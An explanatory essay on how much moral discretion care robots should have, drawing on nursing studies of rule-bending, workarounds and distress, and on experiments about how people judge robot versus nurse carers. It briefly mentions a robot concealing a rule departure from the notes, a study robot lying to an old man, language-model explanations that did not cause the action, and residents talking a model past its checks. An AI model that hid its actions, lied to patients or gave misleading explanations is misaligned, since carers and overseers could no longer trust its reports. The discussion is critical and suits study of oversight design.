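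Three of these reasons bear directly on care robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the claim of inevitability fails because a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. They cite Corti, software that warns an emergency call-taker that a caller may be having a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human. A robot that tells a nurse about a missed pill is in much the same position.

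The machine ethicists who reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* disagree about whether moral machines are inevitable. Anderson and Anderson consider it inevitable only that autonomous machines will do ethically significant things. Fabio Fossa argues that the choice comes earlier, when people decide whether to automate a whole task. If the task requires moral agency when a person does it, he argues, automating all of it hands over the moral role too. Adam Poulsen thinks the shortage of carers will make moral machines necessary, though not inevitable. Redín and Sison (2023), in a separate discussion, accept that artificial moral agents already exist but deny that this obliges anyone to use them or develop them further.

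Fossa's point is the most useful because it supports the division of labour that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe proposed, in which the robot brings the pill and a person deals with a refusal. The staff shortage Poulsen describes is a good reason to automate fetching the pill, but it is a reason to automate decisions about refusals only if nurses spend a lot of time on those decisions or residents suffer while waiting for a decision.

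On preventing harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot that avoids hurting people is safe, and that we don't need to call it moral. Poulsen's examples suggest that safety is too narrow an aim. A robot that never bumps into anyone can still fail a lonely resident if it can't recognise that she needs company. He would let care robots make ethical decisions to fit their care to each person's values, but not where this could interfere with safety measures. He sees no need for it in a surgical robot.

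The claim that machines would reason better than humans has some basis. Sharkey lists Arkin's reasons for expecting robots to behave more ethically than soldiers, including that robots have no need to protect themselves and no emotions to cloud their judgement. Similarly, a robot on a night shift does not get tired or frightened. However, showing that it reasons better about a disputed case would require agreement about the right answer. Poulsen concludes that because there are no absolute moral truths, machines should have only "limited moral freedom", to decide within situations that people have chosen in advance. The robot would then have no discretion in an unforeseen emergency, where the case for discretion is strongest.

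Even a robot that reasoned better than any nurse could lack the authority to overrule a resident who told it to stay out of the bathroom. Her objection to its entering is much weaker if she agreed last week that it may come in when she does not answer, because she delegated the decision herself. The objection is strongest when the robot overrules a competent person on its manufacturer's authority.

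### Comparing the safeguards

A care home that gives a robot some discretion can limit the damage in several ways. Keeping the robot to a narrow task does the most to make the other safeguards workable, because people can think through the few things it might do. But the robot will then sometimes do nothing useful when a resident has an unusual problem.

Testing finds mistakes before they harm a resident, but ruling out rare ones takes a great many tests. A robot that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a home with 40 residents and four medication rounds a day, that error rate would mean more than one mistake a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real life, which is least likely for the unforeseen situations where discretion is supposed to help. Testers should vary how people describe a situation,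 as Nokhiz and colleagues tried to do, and repeat the tests whenever the manufacturer updates the model.

Logs help only after the event, and only if someone reads them. Someone checking them could find that a robot keeps entering the same resident's bathroom too early, a fault that occurred in the bathroom simulation. The home should store the logs outside the robot, since a person who can change the robot's ethics can probably change its records too.

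A robot's explanation is more useful if it comes before the action. How far staff should trust it depends on the system. The principle that the Andersons' robot gives as its reason is the one that determined its action. A language model can produce a convincing reason even if that reason didn't lead to the action, so staff should check its explanations against its behaviour.

Human review is the only one of these safeguards that leaves the decision with a person, and it suits the medication dilemma, where there is usually time for it. It works less well when the reviewer has little to do except agree. Ben Byford, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, cites research on automated cars which found that expecting people to stay alert during a ride "may be overly optimistic". A nurse who has approved the robot's last 200 suggestions may not look closely at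 the next one. The home could ask her to review only the cases that matter most, such as a third missed dose or a resident who objects, but the robot would then have to recognise those cases.

The Science Robotics paper recommends combining clearer rules for the model, checks at several stages between its plan and the robot's movements, and training data about safety. Several checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If the same language model plans, explains and approves an action, a resident who talks the model into a mistake may get past all three steps.

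## How health carers decide, and how people judge a robot in their place

People who argue about care robots often use a good nurse as the standard, one who knocks before opening the bathroom door and asks a resident why she is refusing her pill. But real nurses are sometimes rushed, exhausted or mistaken, and they differ in how they treat rules. Anyone who thinks robots should act beyond their rules because carers do needs to know when and why carers do this, and whether it helps patients.

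### What guides a carer

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, summarise how a nurse should respond under the International Council of Nurses' professional code when a patient refuses treatment. The nurse should respect the refusal, give the patient the information he needs to decide well, and consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment is affecting his ability to decide.

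Under the code, nobody may force the blood pressure pill on the resident it makes dizzy, and someone should explain to her what could happen without it. But the code leaves open how often the nurse should raise the subject again, and whether the nurse should ring the doctor tonight or wait until Thursday.

For those decisions, the nurse relies on her training, her colleagues and what she knows about the resident. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* (Ulrich, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes nurses deciding when to apply a protocol and when to depart from it to respect what a patient wants. The paper grounds these decisions in the principles of medical ethics, which are the three duties in the medication dilemma plus fairness, which matters as soon as a second resident is waiting.

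Their account also includes empathy. When a nurse interviews a new patient, she responds to his strengths and fears with words, gestures and eye contact while she assesses his mental state. She comforts him and learns what he needs in the same conversation.

Ulrich and colleagues also cite an American nursing association's view that moral agency has three elements: noticing an ethical issue, making a choice and acting on it. A nurse can fail at any of them. She may not notice that the resident holds on to the furniture when walking. Or she may notice and decide to ring the doctor, but then be too afraid to do it because he was angry the last time she rang. Most ethical software for robots concentrates on the choice, because the designers have already decided which facts the robot will look for, and fear won't stop it from acting.

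This is nursing at its best. Studies of what nurses and paramedics actually do give a more mixed picture.

### Bending rules for patients

The nursing researcher Hutchinson used the term "responsible subversion" for when nurses bend rules for a patient's sake. The idea came from observations and interviews in a study of unprofessional behaviour among hospital nurses, and from later in-depth interviews with 21 nurses from four clinical areas. Hutchinson found four phases: the nurse evaluates the situation, predicts what will happen, bends the rule and covers for doing so.

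Suppose visitors must leave a ward by eight, and a dying man's daughter arrives at nine. The nurse judges that the rule is there to let patients rest, predicts that a quiet visit will disturb nobody, lets the daughter in, and leaves the visit out of her notes. Robots can already carry out crude versions of the first two phases, since Winfield's robots predict the results of their actions before choosing one. Nobody should want a robot to copy the last phase, leaving the visit out of the notes.

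Hutchinson found that whether nurses bent rules like this depended on their knowledge, experience and ideology (presumably their beliefs about what nursing is for). Interviews are a good way to learn how such nurses bend rules, but interviews with 21 nurses can't show how common the practice is or whether their patients did better as a result.

HealthLeaders Media reported that a researcher named Gary asked 106 critical care nurses to describe a time when a policy, procedure or guideline did not fit a patient's needs, and what they did about it. Gary found many cases of nurses bending or breaking rules for patients, often in emergencies and at the end of life. But Gary had asked only for occasions when the rules did not fit, so the answers are weak evidence of how often such occasions arise.

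Hospital records would not settle the matter either. Nurses may not record a departure from the rules because they fear a reprimand, or because the electronic chart only has a box to tick for a completed task. Foley, an editor at the American Journal of Nursing, quotes an argument that nurses need a safe way to report departures they make for patients, because otherwise nobody can learn which kinds of care lead to which results. One nurse who replied to Foley's post works nights, when doctors are harder to reach, and recalled making decisions for patients that could be risky. Malle's robot nurse is in a similar position with the patient who begs for morphine, but it lacks a human nurse's training and experience.

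Paramedics work without direct supervision even during the day, and may have to decide quickly whether to give a drug or which hospital to drive to. In *Patients, Protocols, and Prosocial Behavior*, Borry and Henderson (2020) surveyed paramedics about breaking rules to help patients, which they defined much as Morrison did. Paramedics' tendency to do this was related to their expertise, experience, willingness to take risks and conformity, and to aspects of their organisation's ethical climate, meaning the shared sense of how people there should handle right and wrong. It was not significantly related to their empathy.

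The result on empathy counts against the idea that empathy gets a carer, or a robot, to go beyond the rules. But empathy might still help a paramedic to recognise the right moment to break a rule, even if it doesn't make her break rules more often. Borry and Henderson studied how inclined paramedics were to break rules, not how well they chose when to break them.

### Workarounds and their costs

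Carers also depart from procedures for reasons that have little to do with a patient's good. In *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies, half of them from the United States. They define a workaround as behaviour that gets round a real or perceived obstacle to reach a goal more easily, and that may differ from the official procedure. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a patient's barcode because the patient's wristband is too crumpled to read. The patient gets his medicine on time, but the scan no longer confirms that the right patient is in the bed.

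Workarounds can bypass safety checks, hide faults in a system and undermine standard practice. They can also keep care going when a system has failed and show where a procedure needs to change. Debono and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed mostly described workarounds negatively but that few had measured their impact, so it is unclear whether patients gain or lose from them overall.

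The ethicist Banja has no doubt that many shortcuts expose patients to more risk. The article that quotes him also cites a 2008 US government report in which only 25% of 1,256 hospitals followed all 27 safe-practice guidelines. Kindness seems unlikely to explain most of those lapses.

In The Hastings Center's *Are Workarounds Ethical in Health Care Systems?*, Berlinger notes that professionals may bend a rule for a patient who needs care he is not eligible for, but may also use workarounds to avoid patients they find difficult. A robot that skipped a rude resident on its round would be using the second kind of workaround.

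Even when a nurse breaks a rule out of kindness, keeping quiet about it has a drawback. If she leaves the daughter's visit out of her notes, the visiting rule stays as it is, and the next family may meet a stricter nurse.

### Convention on the ward

Nurses also conform more than stories of subversion suggest. Reviews by Dierckx de Casterlé, Goethals, Gastmans and colleagues found that they tended to follow convention when facing ethical dilemmas.

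Two studies examine a single institution, the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. The survey *Perception of the ethical climate among hospital employees* (2025) analysed 401 questionnaires, including 175 from doctors and 131 from nursing staff. The two dominant ethical climates were "company rules" and "laws and professional codes". Doctors scored higher than other staff on "personal morality".

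*Perception of the Ethical Climate Among Hospital Employees* (2026) complicates this result. It reports on focus groups at the same hospital with 31 people, including 14 nurses. They mostly followed their own professional values, because the hospital had given them no explicit rules for ethical dilemmas. They did not seem to enjoy this freedom, and called on the administration to set such rules. This is only one hospital, but it suggests that carers who already have to use their judgement may want more guidance rather than fewer rules.

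The evidence that nurses bend rules can be reconciled with the evidence that they conform, because bending a rule can be a way of conforming to the group. Debono and colleagues found that nurses use workarounds together as well as individually, and that group norms, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to appear competent all influence their use. A nurse who signs for a drug check she did not watch is following the local rule if everyone on her ward does the same, even though she is breaking the written one. She may feel uneasy about it. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inevitable tension" in using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

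This is a problem for any robot that learns ethics by watching carers. It would see the signature on the drug check and the daughter's late visit as common, tolerated departures from the rules. To learn that the first is a bad habit and the second a kindness, it would need the reasons for them, which nurses may not have written down.

### Distress and exhaustion

Sometimes a carer knows what a patient needs but cannot provide it. A nurse may be convinced that the dizzy resident should see a doctor tonight, but her manager insists on waiting until Thursday. Researchers call this strain moral distress. It differs from a dilemma because the nurse has no doubt about what to do. Over time it can lead to burnout, exhaustion in which people often become detached from their work.

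Bayat, Shahriari and Keshvari (2019), in *The relationship between moral distress in nurses and ethical climate*, surveyed 300 nurses in six Iranian hospitals and found that their moral distress was moderate on average. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of hospital ethical climate on ICU nurses’ ethical behavior*, surveyed 222 intensive care nurses at three hospitals in Henan, China. Nurses who rated their hospital's ethical climate more highly tended to report more moral courage and more ethical behaviour. A supportive hospital may help nurses to act on what they know, or courageous nurses may think better of their hospitals. We cannot tell from a correlation which explanation is right.

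We know less about how distress changes particular decisions. A nurse whose manager keeps overruling her may stop raising concerns, and an exhausted nurse may not notice a resident gripping the bed rail. Burnout might make a carer follow a bad rule because that takes less effort than questioning it, or it might equally make her skip a good one. These effects are plausible, but neither survey tested them by comparing how distressed and undistressed nurses decided about the same patient. If they are real, we cannot assume that a carer who bends a rule has thought harder than one who follows it.

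A robot doesn't burn out, but it could add to the nurses' distress. If the home requires staff to act on every alert from the robot, a nurse who already knows why a resident skipped her vitamin tablet may have to wake her to discuss it.

### A nurse and a robot at the same bedside

Suppose a nurse and a robot each visit the resident whose pill makes her dizzy. The nurse may see her turn pale and reach for the bed rail as she stands up. The robot can respond only to what its sensors and software detect, although it may have a more exact record of when she last took the pill. Ulrich and colleagues think that AI cannot replace the empathy, presence and shared understanding in a nurse's assessment, but they argue for this without testing it. A robot that asked "How do you feel when you stand up?" would at least find out about the dizziness.

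A nurse who has looked after the resident for two years may also know that the resident complains about everything except what really worries her. Not all human carers have this advantage. An agency nurse on a first shift may have less information about the resident than a robot with a year's record of her refusals. But that record will include her reasons only if somebody asked for them.

The nurse's motives may be mixed, although people tend to assume they are better than the robot's. She may care about the resident but also fear blame or want to finish on time. A robot doesn't fear blame or want to finish on time, but its settings may reflect the motives of whoever chose them. For example, a manager who bought it to save staff time may have set it to call the nurse as rarely as possible.

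A robot might be better than some nurses at asking for help. A nurse can consult a colleague, who may question her account and suggest something she hasn't thought of, but she may hesitate to wake an irritable doctor. A robot wouldn't hesitate, though it still has to report the right facts. If it reports only "dose missed", the doctor won't learn that the patient is dizzy.

A robot with fixed settings will also treat the same facts the same way at any hour. Nurses vary more, which is unfair to the resident who gets a strict one. But because nurses differ, one may catch another's mistake, whereas a second robot running the same software will probably repeat it. Robots that run on language models may be less consistent, if their decisions change with the wording of a request.

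Finally, a nurse can answer for what she did by explaining herself, apologising and, in a serious case, losing her licence. Ulrich and colleagues deny that present AI systems are moral agents and hold that responsibility for using AI in a clinical setting lies squarely with the human, here the nurse. This is reasonable when she has read and accepted the robot's suggestion, but unfair if the robot bent a rule at night while she was in another wing. Nurses' accountability also has gaps, since a nurse who covers up a broken rule avoids being asked about it.

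### The argument from what carers do

Some carers sometimes use judgement beyond the rules. This justifies robots doing the same only if carers' departures from the rules usually help patients, and if robots share whatever makes those departures helpful.

The evidence that they help is thin because few studies measured the effects. Individual stories can be persuasive, and hardly anyone would want the nurse to send the dying man's daughter home. But nurses who describe bending a rule for a patient are likely to choose cases they are proud of.

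The departures by Hutchinson's nurses were helpful because the nurses drew on knowledge and experience. A hospital does not give a student nurse much discretion in her first week, even though she is human and may be kind. It gives her more as she shows her colleagues what she can do, and her supervisor remains responsible for checking her work. If robots were treated the same way, they would earn discretion one task at a time. For example, a robot that has sensibly delayed reminders about vitamin tablets for a year has not shown that it can judge when to enter a bathroom.

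The reverse argument, that robots should always conform because nurses usually do, is no better, because the conventions on a ward may include bad habits, such as signing for checks that nobody watched, as well as good rules, such as one about consent.

Nurses' rule bending is perhaps more useful as evidence about the rules. If several nurses keep letting families in after eight when a patient is dying, the hospital should add that exception to the written rule. The strict nurse and the robot could then both let the daughter in, and nobody would have to leave anything out of the notes.

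### The same refusal, handled by a nurse or a robot

How people judge a robot in a carer's place is a separate question from how well it would do the job. Soares and colleagues gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, cares at home for a woman with a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the refusal or tells the woman she will have to take the medicine.

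Participants rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below combine the nurse and the robot.

| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the differences in competence and trustworthiness were small. How Lena explained the medicine mattered little. She seemed more trustworthy for rejecting the refusal only when she had described the benefits of taking the medicine (5.54 against 5.01).

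Soares and colleagues found no significant difference in how acceptable people considered the nurse's and the robot's behaviour, although they had expected the nurse's to be more acceptable. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either. Participants rated the nurse slightly warmer than the robot (4.28 against 3.98) and held her considerably more responsible for her decision (4.44 against 3.30).

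The acceptance result is less clear than it looks, because the 16 statements used to measure it included "Lena is sympathetic" and "Lena is nice". Someone could think Lena was right to insist on the medicine and still give her a lower acceptance score because she was not very nice about it. The story also made the two Lenas more alike than a real nurse and robot would be, since both followed medical instructions from an AI system.

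People may accept an insistent robot as readily as an insistent nurse, but object more to a robot than to a human when it uses force. Soares and colleagues describe six earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which the carer had instructions to medicate an unwilling patient by force. People judged robots and humans alike when they respected the patient's refusal, but found force less acceptable from a robot than from a human. In the newer experiment, the story ends with Lena saying that the woman will have to take the medicine, before any force is used. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results.

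If people hold a robot less responsible than a nurse for the same decision, they may assign the remaining responsibility to its manufacturer or the care home, or to nobody. Participants in the experiment were asked only about Lena's responsibility, so the results don't show which.

Soares and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances. They excluded 317 of the 841 people who took part for leaving most questions unanswered or failing an attention check. Nearly half of those who remained had looked after someone at home, but only about 12% had ever needed such care themselves. The story left out what the medicine was for, and people might be less willing to respect a refusal of insulin than of a mild painkiller.

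### Blame for companion robots

Earlier experiments on robots and blame mostly used versions of the trolley problem. In one by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save four than for doing nothing. They also blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing. This second result may not apply to care, because letting a competent adult skip a pill is very different from letting four people die. If it did apply, a robot that stood by while a resident skipped her medicine might get more blame than a nurse who did the same.

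Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, added more ordinary cases. Thirty students sat opposite a robotic head called Immanuel, which an experimenter behind them secretly controlled. Immanuel told them about dilemmas its robot "colleagues" had faced. The students first said what the robot in the story should do, then heard what it had done and rated how much blame it deserved on an 11-point scale up to 100.

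| Choice | Median blame | Alternative | Median blame | Students preferring each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to an old man to get him to exercise | 35 | Do not lie | 10 | 16 and 14 |
| Let a child watch a film the parent has forbidden | 80 | Obey the parent | 0 | 2 and 28 |
| Give a cashier's mistaken overpayment to an orphanage | 70 | Return it | 0 | 3 and 27 |
| Divert a train, killing one miner to save four | 30 | Do not divert it | 50 | 24 and 6 |

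Only the differences for the film and the money remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Wächter and Lindner then added up the blame that robots following different ethical theories would receive across the four cases. The total was 215 points for a utilitarian robot, 60 for a duty-based robot, and between 40 and 65 for a robot that ranked basic human values, depending on how it settled close cases. They suggest that companion robots may do best with rules or values.

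This comparison is unfair to the utilitarian robot. Wächter and Lindner assumed that it would show the film and give away the money, but the cashier has to repay the loss himself, and a parent is also harmed if they cannot trust a babysitter. A utilitarian robot that counted these harms might well obey the parent and return the money, which would lower its total to 65, about the same as the duty-based robot's. The robot with ranked values was almost certain to do well, because Wächter and Lindner worked out the ranking from the same blame scores they used to test it.

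The case of the old man is the closest to care work. The robot falsely tells him that someone will send it to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. Just over half of the students wanted the robot to lie, although its median blame was higher when it lied. Some students said the lie would help him, while others said his health was his own responsibility or the robot should find another way to motivate him. The study had no human carer for comparison, so we can't tell whether students would have blamed a nurse more than the robot for a similar lie.

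### What healthcare workers think of care robots

People who work in healthcare can judge robots against tasks they know. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people who work in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile, for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*. The participants watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or helped people walk.

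Average overall ratings were high, from 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7, but intentions to use the robots were much lower, at 3.5 to 4.9. Participants in Mexico and Chile gave their highest overall rating to the robot that helped people to walk, yet it was the one they least expected to use. The questions about intentions covered only the next one or two years, so perhaps the participants liked the robot but did not expect their employers to buy one soon.

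These ratings are much more favourable than the public attitudes in an older survey of 27 European countries, cited in *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021). More than half of the respondents strongly opposed receiving care from robots, and nearly 90% were uncomfortable with the idea of robots caring for children or the elderly. A nurse who sees a robot lift a heavy patient may think of the strain it spares her back, whereas a member of the public who imagines "care from robots" may think of being alone with one.

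In written answers, the healthcare workers often wanted robots to take over physical and routine work under human supervision. Many were sceptical about using them with psychiatric patients or children, who might not understand what the robot was and could become frightened. One said a robot for helping patients into bed would save little time, because someone would still have to watch it. Another asked who would take the blame if a delivery robot took the wrong drugs to the wrong room.

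Londoño and colleagues did not ask what a robot should do when a patient refuses its help. A nurse who is happy for a robot to bring medicine may not want it to decide how to respond to a refusal. Participants repeatedly said that decisions affecting patients' health should stay with human carers, which suggests that many would not want a robot to make this one.

### Acceptance and being right

Designers need to know what people will accept, since a resident who finds a robot's behaviour offensive may stop talking to it or send it away. But acceptance can depend on things that have no moral importance. Looking more human does not make a robot any more justified in rejecting a patient's refusal, yet among participants in *Ethics 4.0* who read about the robot, those who imagined it as more humanlike tended to find its behaviour slightly more acceptable (a correlation of 0.14).

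The woman in the story has the right to refuse her medicine because she is a competent adult. Strangers gave Lena 5.16 for respecting her decision, but the woman would have had the same right if the ratings had come out the other way. People's judgements are more useful when they bring out a reason that designers had missed, such as the healthcare workers' point that a child might be frightened of the robot.

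Designers also can't tell from the ratings what to do when the ratings conflict. Lena was less acceptable but seemed more competent when she rejected the refusal, and a designer can't maximise both. Soares and colleagues suggest reframing the dilemma, so that the carer accepts that the patient is refusing and tries to understand what she is communicating. The woman said the medicine was unpleasant. Lena could have asked whether it was the taste, and whether the doctor could prescribe it as a capsule, but in all eight versions she went straight from explaining the medicine to announcing her decision.
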